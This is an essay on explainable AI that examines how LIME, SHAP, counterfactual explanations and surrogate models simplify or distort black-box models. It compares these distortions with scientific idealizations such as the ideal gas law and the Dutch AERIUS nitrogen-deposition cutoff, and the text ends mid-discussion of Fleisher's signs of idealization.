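# Idealization in Explainable AI: When an Explanation's Simplifications Help and When They Mislead

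## Explanation methods and what they leave out or distort

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to give people understandable reasons for what a trained model does. Much of the demand for explanations comes from decisions about individuals. Lenders use models to screen applicants, and American courts use them to estimate a defendant's risk of another arrest. These applicants and defendants want to know why they got the result they did. Developers also want explanations, because a model can score well on its test data by relying on patterns that don't hold in other data.

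A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as an applicant's income and debts or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A training procedure adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit the training examples, and a single weight need not correspond to anything a person would call a reason. Even a small network is hard to interpret. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a network with 941 weights, trained to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. Its makers could look at every weight and still not know why the network predicted a low grade for a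 given student.

A black-box model is a trained model whose workings its users, and often its makers, cannot follow. A post hoc explanation is an account of such a model's behaviour, produced after training without changing the model. Many of these accounts rely on a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate the black-box model either everywhere (a global surrogate) or only near one input (a local surrogate). Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, go further and treat any explanation of a prediction as a model itself. On that view, explanations can be expected to lose something, and what they lose depends on the method.

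### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is one of the two leading methods for scoring how much each feature of an input mattered. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* It needs no access to the inside of the black-box model, only the ability to run it:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of an image.
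2. Make many variants by switching off a random selection of those parts (deleting words, greying out patches).
3. Run the black-box model on every variant and record the output.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, allowing only a handful of parts to count. The coefficients of those parts are the explanation.

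In symbols, let $f$ be the black-box model, $g$ the linear one, $x$ the input and $z$ a variant, with $z'$ as its on/off description. LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D$ measures distance and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

A crude explanation can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. The explanation for one post revealed a problem that the accuracy figure alone would not have shown. The influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

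LIME distorts the shape of the model. A linear model gives each word a fixed contribution whatever the other words are, so it cannot represent "not" reversing the effect of "good". Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no good linear explanation if the black-box model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They also concede that the parts available to the explanation may be inadequate. For example, no selection of patches will explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The explanation also depends on the width of the neighbourhood, because the slope of a line fitted to a curve depends on how much of the curve the line covers. Wachter and colleagues found that local models of this kind can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when there is only one variable.

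### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee proposed, also hands out a score to each feature, but it takes its rule for doing so from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value is a way of dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the features are the players and the model's output is the prize. For a model with a set $N$ of $d$ features, the score of feature $j$ for input $x$ is

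$$\phi_j(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ are fixed at their values in $x$ and all the others vary. The bracket is the change in that average when feature $j$ is fixed too. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. So the score is the average change from fixing $j$, taken over every order in which the features could be fixed.

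In a simple example, a model outputs 1 when both of its two features are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature is present in half of all cases, independently of the other. The average output is 1/4 when neither feature is known, 1/2 when one is known to be present, and 1 when both are. The first feature to be revealed therefore adds 1/4 and the second adds 1/2, so averaging over both orders gives each feature a score of 3/8. The scores sum to 3/4, the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 1/4. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the meaning of an absent feature is settled, this is the only additive scoring method that satisfies three conditions: the scores account for the whole output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases its contribution.

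The arithmetic is exact, but the additive form misleads. In this model, neither feature can produce the output without the other, yet the two scores of 3/8 make their contributions look separate.

A second distortion comes from how $v(S)$ is computed. A model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap by averaging, and someone has to choose what to average over. Lundberg and Lee defined the average over inputs that share the known values. Because that is hard to compute, they offered a shortcut that assumes the features are independent. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting version as widely used. It draws the absent features from the whole population, whatever the known ones are. If an applicant is twenty years old, the average can then include twenty-year-olds with thirty years of employment.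 No such person exists, so nothing in training made the model's output for them accurate. The original definition avoids these impossible applicants, but it can attribute part of a prediction to a feature the model never uses, because that feature is correlated with one it does use.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation drops scores altogether and reports a change that would have reversed the decision. In the standard example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement, they search for an input $x'$ that solves

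$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term pushes the model's output towards the desired result $y'$, and the second keeps $x'$ close to the real input $x$. In practice the search raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is near enough to the target.

Everything then hangs on the distance $d$. One student in the law-school data had a grade average of 3.1 and an entrance-exam score of 39, and the network predicted slightly better than average results. What would have made the prediction exactly average? With plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When Wachter and colleagues rescaled each feature by its spread in the data, the answer became a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34. The network was the same both times. (For another student the unscaled distance gave a grade average of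 minus 1.6.)

Sullivan (2024) argues in *SIDEs* that counterfactual explanations distort through selection, because someone has to pick the salient counterfactual out of a larger set. This seems right as an answer to advocates of the method, who point out that a counterfactual comes from the black-box model itself and so cannot be false. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a woman whose lender truthfully tells her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she were a man. Hearing only the lender's explanation invites her to believe that gender played no part, an inference that Wachter and colleagues had themselves warned against.

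Even with better definitions, researchers must choose which qualities of a counterfactual to prioritize. They commonly want it to be close to the original, change few features and describe a realistic case, but according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), many such measures of quality contradict one another. Even measuring closeness requires deciding, for example, how a year of employment compares with a thousand pounds of income. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) objects that methods base this comparison only on the distribution of the training data, which does not establish how difficult the changes would be for a person. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the type of counterfactual that always exists can have very many instances, while a more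 concise type may not exist at all.

### Global surrogates

The oldest of these methods imitates the entire model. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, ran a neural network on many inputs and used its outputs to build a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions that ends in a prediction. Later versions refine how the inputs are sampled or use other readable models, such as lists of if-then rules. In all of them, the readable model, called a surrogate, learns from the black-box model's outputs instead of the true outcomes.

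A short tree used as a surrogate for a black-box model sorts all possible inputs into a few bins and gives every input in a bin the same prediction, so it leaves out any variation in the model's predictions within a bin. The usual check is how often the tree and the model agree. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that even high agreement is not enough, because a surrogate that agrees 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten and the user cannot tell which. Actual agreement can be lower, and in one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method only approached 85%.

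Supporters of surrogate models draw strong conclusions from close agreement between a surrogate and the black-box model. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) hold that a tree that approximates the black-box model well "mirrors the computation" inside it. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that people can interpret a sufficiently similar surrogate in place of the black-box model.

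Other methods describe the network's internal parts. Some use a replacement model, a version of the network in which researchers have swapped some of those parts for simpler, more readable ones. Explanations based on a replacement model leave out whatever the simpler parts fail to reproduce.

### Fidelity without faithfulness

The inference from agreement to shared computation confuses fidelity with faithfulness. Fidelity is how often the surrogate and the black-box model give the same output. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the output, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe as the model's true reasoning process. Researchers use these terms loosely (Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "locally faithful" when they mean that its outputs match nearby), but a surrogate can match the model's output every time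 and still misreport what drives it.

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) shows with an example that perfect fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. Suppose two features, $a$ and $b$, always have the same value in the data. The black-box model outputs yes when $b$ is zero or more, and the explanation outputs yes when $a$ is zero or more. They agree on every case that occurs, so fidelity is perfect, but the explanation names a feature that the model does not use. Only an input in which $a$ and $b$ differ could expose the error, and the data contain none. Fidelity is an average over the cases that occur, while faithfulness also depends on what would happen in other cases.

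Features are rarely perfectly correlated, but an explanation can still match a model's outputs closely while leaving out features the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a bail model from the records of about 32,000 defendants. They designed it to use race and gender and to ignore earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Then they fitted three sets of if-then rules to its outputs. The two sets that left out race and gender matched the model on 97.3% and 98.2% of test cases, and the set that included them matched on 98.9%. A reader who had only these fidelity scores could hardly tell which set showed that the model used race and gender.

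A surrogate can also include a feature that the original model doesn't use. COMPAS is a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its outputs, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. If so, the surrogate explained COMPAS's scores partly by race, even though COMPAS did not use race directly.

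### Which falsehoods are acceptable?

Rudin concludes that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that fully matched the black-box model would make the model unnecessary. Jacovi and Goldberg start from a similar premise, that an approximation loses information by definition, but they conclude that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree and that the useful question is when an explanation is faithful enough. In the natural sciences, as Sullivan points out, researchers rely on idealization, deliberately misrepresenting a target to serve some purpose, and count it a success, so falsehood alone is not enough to make an explanation bad.

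For example, a lender's model might use three yes-or-no features of an applicant: sufficient income ($x_1$), low debt ($x_2$) and a favoured postcode ($x_3$). It would approve the loan when $x_1$ holds and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ holds.

| Sufficient income ($x_1$) | Low debt ($x_2$) | Favoured postcode ($x_3$) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
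| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |

Anyone can understand a model this small without help, and so can compare an explanation of it with the eight rows and see where they differ. Every one of these methods conveys something false when taken as an account of why a model decided as it did, and it is harder to judge which of those falsehoods are acceptable.

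## What counts as an idealization

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg defines idealization as "the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories". Sullivan introduces the idea with the map of the London Underground because its designers did more than leave out detail. They drew tangled, rarely straight tunnels as tidy, mostly straight lines, which makes it easier for passengers to find their way.

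The map also omits London's streets, but nobody takes the omission to mean that London has none. A misprint that put a station on the wrong line would be false, but it would be an error because nobody would have chosen it. A timetable that gives a nineteen-minute journey as twenty minutes is an approximation, close enough to the truth for the people who rely on it.

These boundaries are not always sharp. In an equation, leaving out friction has the same effect as setting it to zero, so the omission becomes a false claim. A simplification can also become intentional only after it is introduced. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, dates from the 1660s, when nobody knew enough about molecules to deliberately ignore the forces between them. Physicists today know about those forces and still use the law.

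The small-angle rule for a pendulum is harder to label as an approximation or an idealization. The force pulling a pendulum back to the middle is proportional to $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the pendulum's angle from vertical in radians. Physicists usually replace $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$ because the equation of motion then has a simple solution. The two are equal only at zero, and the error is about 0.1% at 5 degrees and 11% at 45 degrees. The rule seems like an approximation because the error is small for small swings and easy to calculate. But it also seems like an idealization, because the simplified equation describes a pendulum that does not exist, one that takes exactly as long over a wide swing as over a narrow one.

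Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, call $\sin\theta=\theta$ an idealization and then judge it by the size of its error. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, reserve the word "falsehood" for claims that fall short of approximate truth, and at 5 degrees the rule would hardly count as one. Borderline cases like this matter less than they seem to, because whichever label applies, a user still has to ask how large the error is and what the calculation is for.

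### The ideal gas law

The ideal gas law relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and absolute temperature $T$ of a gas of $N$ particles by $PV=NkT$, where $k$ is a constant of nature. Physicists can derive it from the partition function, a sum over every state the gas could be in, weighted according to the energy $E$ of the state:

$$Z=\sum e^{-E/kT}$$

The false assumption enters at the next step. If the particles do not interact, each can be anywhere in the container regardless of where the others are. Each therefore contributes a factor of $V$, along with some factor $f(T)$ that depends only on temperature, and the sum becomes $Z=V^N f(T)^N$. The pressure follows from how $\ln Z$ changes with volume:

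$$P=kT\,\frac{\partial \ln Z}{\partial V}=\frac{NkT}{V}$$

Real molecules attract one another at a distance and repel one another close up. Putting those forces back gives the virial expansion, written here for one mole of gas with volume $v$ and gas constant $R$:

$$\frac{Pv}{RT}=1+\frac{B}{v}+\frac{C}{v^2}+\frac{D}{v^3}+\dots$$

The coefficient $B$ accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, $C$ for triplets, and so on. The ideal gas law keeps the 1 and drops the rest.

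For carbon dioxide near room temperature, the measured value of $B$ is about −0.12 litres per mole. At atmospheric pressure a mole takes up about 24.5 litres, so $B/v$ is about −0.005, and the ideal gas law overstates the pressure by half a percent. If the same gas is compressed to a fiftieth of that volume, the law predicts 50 atmospheres, but $B/v$ is now about −0.24. The triplet term offsets a couple of percentage points of that reduction, and the true pressure is nearer 39 atmospheres. The molecules interact in both cases, so the assumption is equally false, but it causes a large error in the pressure only when the gas is dense.

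The ideal gas law can predict a gas's pressure correctly even when the interactions it ignores between molecules matter. Nitrogen at 0 °C exerts less pressure than the law predicts up to about 120 atmospheres, and more beyond that. Around the crossover, the law is almost exactly right because the effects of attraction and repulsion happen to cancel. It would be wrong to infer from this match that the molecules hardly affect one another. Similarly, a surrogate model can match a black-box model's outputs while misrepresenting what drives them.

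### The Dutch nitrogen model

Sullivan's contrasting case comes from the Netherlands, where nitrogen from traffic, farms and factories damages protected nature areas. Anyone who wants a permit for a new road or livestock shed must use a program called AERIUS Calculator to work out how much nitrogen the project would add to those areas. For road traffic, the program used to stop calculating 5 kilometres from the road. For farms, it had no distance limit and stopped only when the contribution fell to 0.005 moles of nitrogen per hectare per year.

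Roest, van der Maas and colleagues (2021), in *Verkenning afstandsgrens project-specifieke depositieberekeningen*, a study for the Dutch health and environment institute RIVM, show how much the 5-kilometre limit left out. A source close to the ground, such as traffic, deposits only about 6% of its nitrogen oxides within that distance. Their example source still added 0.03 moles per hectare per year at 5 kilometres, six times the level at which the program would have stopped calculating for a farm.

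Sullivan says the institute introduced the limit to reduce computation, and that the model then attributed too much of the pollution to farms. The Dutch documents support a narrower claim. Roest and colleagues call the limit a policy choice and report no technical obstacle to calculating further. The limit also applied only to permits. RIVM's national monitoring followed traffic emissions across the whole country, so its estimates of each sector's contribution did not depend on the limit. The limit was unfair between permit applicants because a road builder could ignore all nitrogen that settled beyond 5 kilometres, while a farmer had to count it until the amount per hectare fell to the program's minimum. Both calculations missed nitrogen that settled thinly over long distances.

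In *Meer meten, robuuster rekenen* (2020), an official expert committee, the Adviescollege Meten en Berekenen Stikstof, judged the Dutch system of measurements and models fit for purpose at the national scale but AERIUS Calculator unfit for granting permits. It cited the unequal treatment of sectors and a policy demand for more local detail than the science could support. The Raad van State, the country's highest administrative court, considered the 5-kilometre limit in a case about a motorway near Arnhem. It found that the minister had given no good explanation for cutting off traffic emissions but not those of livestock farms or shipping (*Minister I&W moet stikstofgevolgen tracébesluit ViA15 beter motiveren*, 2021).

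Since January 2022 the program has stopped its calculation at 25 kilometres for every source. In answers published by the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2022), the minister responsible for nitrogen policy wrote that this had removed the unequal treatment, and denied that the handling of the committee's advice had disadvantaged any sector. The new limit is still a big distortion, since Roest and colleagues' example source deposits only 11% of its nitrogen oxides within 20 kilometres. Yet the court accepted the limit in 2023, as the trade publication Agraaf reported in *Afkapgrens van 25 kilometer voor stikstofneerslag blijft overeind*. The change left the calculation inaccurate but made it treat a road and a farm alike, which matters a great deal when officials use it to decide who may build.

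### Galilean, minimalist and multiple-model idealization

Weisberg sorts idealizations into three types, based on why scientists introduce them and what scientists intend to do with them afterwards. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg argue in *Idealization* (2014) that each type has its own justification, so an objection that succeeds against one may not apply to another.

In Galilean idealization, scientists distort a problem because they cannot yet solve the real one. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom treated the nucleus as stationary and ignored relativity, although the electron moves fast enough for relativity to matter. These distortions made the calculation possible, and within a few years Arnold Sommerfeld had added relativity to the model. Scientists justify such distortions on the grounds that later work will reduce them.

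In minimalist idealization, the scientist keeps the difference-makers, the factors whose change or removal would change the outcome, and distorts only what makes no difference. The simpler model is meant to show what matters, so a more powerful computer is no reason to give it up.

With multiple-model idealization, scientists keep several incompatible models of one target and use each for a different aim. Engineers treat water as a continuous fluid when they calculate its flow through a pipe, and chemists treat it as separate molecules when they explain why a drop of ink spreads. Water cannot be both, and nobody is waiting for a single model to replace the two. (AI explanations also have users with very different aims.)

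The same false assumption can belong to more than one type of idealization, depending on why it is made. A physicist who finds the full calculation too hard, and so assumes that molecules do not interact, is doing Galilean idealization. A colleague who could do the calculation, but makes the same assumption to show that interactions hardly matter in a thin gas, is doing minimalist idealization. Their equations are identical, but better methods of calculation would give only the first physicist a reason to drop the assumption.

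### Must the distorted factors be irrelevant?

Michael Strevens has given the most influential defence of minimalist idealization. On his view, to explain an outcome is to show how its causes entail it. A factor makes a difference if removing it breaks the entailment, and an idealization may falsify the factors that make no difference. Collin Rice, in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, quotes Strevens's description of the distorted factors as "details that do not matter to the explanatory target".

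Strevens argues that falsifying such details is more informative than leaving them out. A physicist who sets the forces between molecules to zero shows more vividly that those forces do not matter here than one who never mentions them. Readers of a more exact derivation that carried the forces through every line might think that they did matter.

Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik are more permissive about idealization. For Elgin, a model can display a feature it shares with its target, much as a paint card displays a colour, and its other features need not be accurate. Potochnik holds that scientists usually look for causal patterns, which are regularities that hold across many messy cases, and that a real system embodies many such patterns at once. Scientists may have to suppress real causes to expose one of these patterns. Potochnik explicitly rejects the requirement that idealized factors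 be unimportant.

Potochnik and Strevens disagree here, as a model of segregated cities by the economist Thomas Schelling illustrates. Schelling placed two types of agent on a grid, and their only preference was that at least 30% of their neighbours be of their own type. An unsatisfied agent moves to the nearest free square. After many rounds the grid is segregated, although no agent wanted that. The model leaves out moving costs, discriminatory lending and segregation laws. Sullivan and Khalifa point out that such laws caused part of the segregation in Baltimore.

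By Strevens's rule, Schelling's model is a bad explanation of segregation in Baltimore because it distorts difference-makers. On Potochnik's view, it can still be a good account of a pattern Baltimore shares with other cities, in which mild preferences add up to sharp separation. A defender of Strevens can partly reconcile the two views by asking instead why segregation tends to arise wherever people have such preferences, since Baltimore's laws may make no difference to that. This seems fair, but it works only if users of the model remember which question it answers. A city council that used the model to explain segregation in its own city would learn nothing about its past laws, and Strevens's stricter rule protects better against that mistake.

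### Does the false part contribute anything?

Doyle, Egan and colleagues call the ideal gas law the central case in the dispute over whether understanding requires truth. Strevens and Elgin credit the law's false assumption with helping people understand gases. Sullivan and Khalifa reply that the assumption is only a convenience.

According to one argument, whatever the ideal gas law teaches about gases comes from the parts of it that are approximately true. The law assumes that molecules don't interact, which simplifies the calculation and makes it easier to notice that the forces between them are irrelevant. But the virial expansion leads to the same conclusion without the false assumption, because its extra terms shrink towards zero in a thin gas. The assumption leads to the right conclusion only because this more accurate calculation agrees with it. If the extra terms had stayed large,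 the idealization would have wrongly implied that the forces were irrelevant.

They also argue that something can lead people to a truth without being valuable as a source of knowledge. In their example, people grasp that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only after accepting that gas particles are a community of sentient beings who have banished Einstein. Few would credit this story with any value as evidence or reasoning, even though it leads people to a truth.

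A harder case for Sullivan and Khalifa is a theorem by the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller, which seems useful precisely because it is false. It holds that in a perfect market, with no taxes and equally informed investors, a firm's value does not depend on how much of its funding is debt. Real firms' values do depend on it, and economists learn why by asking which features of real markets the theorem leaves out. Sullivan and Khalifa respond that statistical studies of actual firms can supply the same contrast, and that only such studies could show that real firms depart from the theorem.

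The best reply appeals to human limits. A person who cannot follow the accurate calculation does not gain understanding from its existence. If they can follow only the idealized version, its simplicity seems to be part of what makes understanding possible. Sullivan and Khalifa anticipate this reply. They call the ease with which people can grasp a model its legibility, and they are willing to grant that scientists need legible models. But they deny that anyone has shown legibility to be valuable in the way that truth and good reasoning are, since a crackpot theory can be perfectly legible.

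That answer protects their thesis but makes it matter less in practice. Someone choosing between an accurate account that nobody can follow and a simplified one that people can follow needs legibility, whatever kind of value it has. Their third step is still a useful warning that being easy to follow doesn't count in an explanation's favor if its conclusion would not hold up in the accurate version. They also claim less than the title *Much Ado About Nothing?* might suggest. They aim to put the burden of proof on those who think falsehoods have this kind of value, and they leave open that someone may yet produce a convincing example.

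In *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, Rice rejects the assumption behind all of this, that one can tell a model's true parts from its false ones. According to Rice, the usual defence of idealization assumes that a real system divides into relevant and irrelevant features, that a model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts, and that the accurate parts match the relevant features. Rice argues that many of the best scientific models don't meet these conditions. Their idealizations run through the whole model and make its mathematics possible, so removing them would leave no accurate part to inspect.

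The ideal gas derivation partly illustrates this. The assumption of non-interacting particles lets the partition function split into $N$ identical factors, and every later line depends on that split. In this case, though, physicists can separate the error from the rest, because the virial expansion lists the corrections term by term. Rice's claim is strongest where nobody has such a list. Wayne (2010), in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, reaches a related conclusion, that limiting explanation to "harmless" or "controllable" idealizations is an untenable half-measure. If Rice and Wayne are right, a rule that permits only irrelevant distortions cannot be applied to some successful models, and scientists need another way to decide whether to trust those models.

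### Checking by de-idealization

The traditional way to test an idealization is de-idealization, which means restoring some of the missing detail, or comparing the model with a more realistic one, to see whether the result still holds. The idea goes back to the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who used Bohr's atom as an example. Sommerfeld's relativistic version gave slightly different energy levels, matched fine details of the hydrogen spectrum that Bohr's had missed, and reduced to Bohr's model at low speeds. This gave physicists reason to think that Bohr's results had not depended on ignoring relativity.

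Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan, in *Deidealization*, object to the idea that scientists start with the full complexity of the world, simplify it and can then reverse the simplifications, because scientists often start with a simple model and have no complete description to return to. Potochnik adds that scientists seldom try to remove idealizations, and describes them as rampant and unchecked. In Potochnik's view, some are permanent because nobody aims to remove them.

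Luo and Chua argue that checking a model is worthwhile even though nobody can compare it with a complete description of reality. A model gains some support if it comes close, in the respects that matter for its use, to something that scientists have independent reason to consider more realistic, even if that thing is idealized too. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how the arms and legs swing in walking, but not for studying facial expressions. Users don't have to switch to the more realistic model after the check. Luo and Chua describe three forms of this check.

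**Intra-model de-idealization** varies a quantity within one family of models. For a mole of gas, the van der Waals equation adds a constant $a$ for the attraction between molecules and a constant $b$ for the space they take up:

$$\left(P+\frac{a}{v^2}\right)(v-b)=RT$$

Setting both constants in the van der Waals equation to zero gives the ideal gas law. Expanding the equation in powers of $1/v$ gives $B=b-a/RT$ as the coefficient of the first correction, which shows that molecular volume and attraction have opposite effects and that attraction matters less as the gas gets hotter. This is the most exact form of check because it shows both where the idealization works and where it stops working. However, it requires an adjustable parameter, and Rice's cases may not have one.

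**Inter-model de-idealization** means checking whether a result reappears in models built differently. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, where the theory breaks down. Physicists long suspected that the symmetry had produced them, but Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved that singularities arise under much more general conditions, without that symmetry. Their theorems used a somewhat different definition of a singularity, so Luo and Chua claim only that the concept carries over, and no equation turns smoothly into another. The comparison can also be with a model from another field. Physicists have defended the claim that gravitational waves carry energy by comparing them with electromagnetic waves, for which the point is settled, although Luo and Chua acknowledge that the depth of the likeness is open to dispute. Because this kind of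 check tests a result as a whole, it at least partly answers Rice.

**Measurement de-idealization** compares the model's predictions with observations over time. As scientists refine the idealized assumptions, the predictions should move closer to measurements from a range of settings. Users can judge from the remaining gap how far to trust the model at each stage. The pattern of the gap can also suggest what the model omits, since a planet that drifts steadily away from its predicted position would indicate a different omission from one that drifts away and returns.

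Luo and Chua anticipate the complaint that this is too generous. They don't mind if readers decline to call comparisons with measurements or with models from another field de-idealization, and the name matters less than the standard. Potochnik may be right that scientists leave most idealizations unchecked, but that is a weak reason to leave them unchecked when a mistake would harm other people. In the Dutch case, the national monitoring already used a more complete calculation, yet it still took an expert committee and a court to force the question of why the calculation for road permits should stop at 5 kilometres.

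Luo and Chua hold that a single successful prediction, with no later refinement, does little to justify an idealization. For example, the ideal gas law describes nitrogen almost perfectly at 120 atmospheres, but a second measurement at 300 atmospheres would reveal its error.

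## Are after-the-fact explanations mere rationalizations?

Some critics think post hoc explanations resemble rationalizations rather than maps or gas laws. A person who rationalizes acts for one reason and afterwards gives another that sounds better. If these critics are right, a lender that attaches LIME scores to a refusal has told the applicant a plausible story, and the applicant may be worse off for believing it.

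### The case against surrogates

Rudin objects that a surrogate that perfectly matched the black-box model would make that model unnecessary, while an imperfect one is sometimes wrong without warning. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to medical devices in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*. They point out that the reasons a surrogate offers may have no causal connection to how the model reached its result. A doctor who reads those reasons may gain what they call "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the device works.

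The dilemma is weaker for local surrogates. Many neural networks consist of units that are either off or exactly linear, so around almost any input there is a small region where the network's raw output is a linear function of the input. A linear surrogate could match the network perfectly throughout that region but be useless everywhere else, so the network would still be needed. This defends local surrogates in principle more than in practice, because LIME deletes whole words or image patches, and the altered inputs will generally fall outside such a region.

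The interpretable models that Rudin recommends also make mistakes that users can't spot at the time, so unpredictable errors alone are not enough to condemn a method. A lender eventually learns who repaid, but nobody learns whether the reason in a refusal letter was the real one unless someone tests it on the model. I think the core of the objection is that people act on these explanations without getting the feedback that would expose a bad one.

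Babic and colleagues add that explanations can hinder accident investigations, because an investigator who relies on an approximation may look for the fault in the wrong place. Many medical systems chain together several black-box components, each of which would need its own approximate explanation.

Babic and colleagues don't draw Rudin's conclusion, though. They would rather have regulators demand clinical trials than explanations. Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how anyone tested them, and rely on the regulator's approval. Babic and colleagues think accuracy matters more than understanding for a network that detects more than fifteen kinds of irregular heartbeat. But they would choose an interpretable model to decide which kidney patients get a scarce dialysis machine, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires a procedure that people can inspect beforehand.

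### Fleisher's reply

The philosopher Will Fleisher answers the objection by first restating it as an argument with three premises:

1. A post hoc explanation is a model that computes a different function from the black-box model.
2. Its fidelity is imperfect, so the two sometimes give different outputs.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

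It follows that post hoc explanations probably don't provide significant understanding. On this view, people may learn something from an explanation, but not enough for its purpose, which is a milder charge than ersatz understanding. Fleisher considers it the strongest version of the objection because it is easier to defend and would still show that the methods are inadequate.

Fleisher grants the first two premises, which are plainly true of LIME, but rejects the third because many scientific models have both faults. The ideal gas law is one, yet students who learn it understand gases better than before.

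That claim needs an account of understanding, and Fleisher takes most of it from Potochnik. A person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation of it and can use the information it contains. The explanation must convey a causal pattern, which is a regularity in how changing one thing, with everything else held fixed, changes another. So an applicant understands a refusal if they know that the model's decisions vary with income and can work out how a higher income would have affected the decision. Merely feeling that one understands doesn't count as understanding. Understanding also comes in degrees. A layperson who connects wildfires with heat and drought understands them to some extent, but less than a climate scientist does.

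This standard is stricter than its use in defence of LIME might suggest. If COMPAS doesn't use race, an explanation that cites race describes no causal pattern in COMPAS, and a defendant who relied on it would make wrong predictions about the score. Fleisher similarly requires that if a lender tells an applicant their income was too low, low income must have driven the decision. The reply therefore permits falsehoods elsewhere in an explanation, as long as the pattern it reports is real.

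The word "probably" in the third premise also limits what Fleisher can show. Examples of idealized models that give understanding refute the claim that models with these faults never give it, but explanations with these faults may still usually fail. Fleisher admits that LIME and SHAP often seem to disagree about which features mattered, that people can manipulate such methods, and that successful uses may be rare at present. Fleisher's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks post hoc explanation could never work, but it offers little reassurance to someone relying on a LIME explanation today.

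### Three signs of idealization, tested on LIME

Idealizations and plain mistakes are both false, so Fleisher proposes three signs that a falsehood is an idealization: it makes the model simpler, it flags what makes no difference, or it focuses attention on one causal pattern.

LIME clearly simplifies. A person could work through its linear model with pen and paper, and a bar chart can display the result. But as Fleisher concedes, anyone can write down a simple model that is obviously false, so simplicity alone is weak evidence.

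Flagging means giving a factor a value so obviously false that competent readers take it to mean the factor doesn't matter, as when the ideal gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero. LIME gives many features a weight of zero and greys out the parts of a photograph that it treats as unimportant. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies, the parts that remained visible were snow, so a developer could see that the classifier was relying on the background.

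But a zero in a LIME explanation is not obviously false. An applicant who reads that their postcode had no weight has no background knowledge that would lead them to doubt it, and will take it as a finding. Some zeros appear only because LIME gives weight to a handful of features and assigns zero to the rest, even if they had some effect. The part of an image that an explanation shows can also reveal less than it seems to. Rudin shows two saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced an output, for the same photograph of a dog. The map for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

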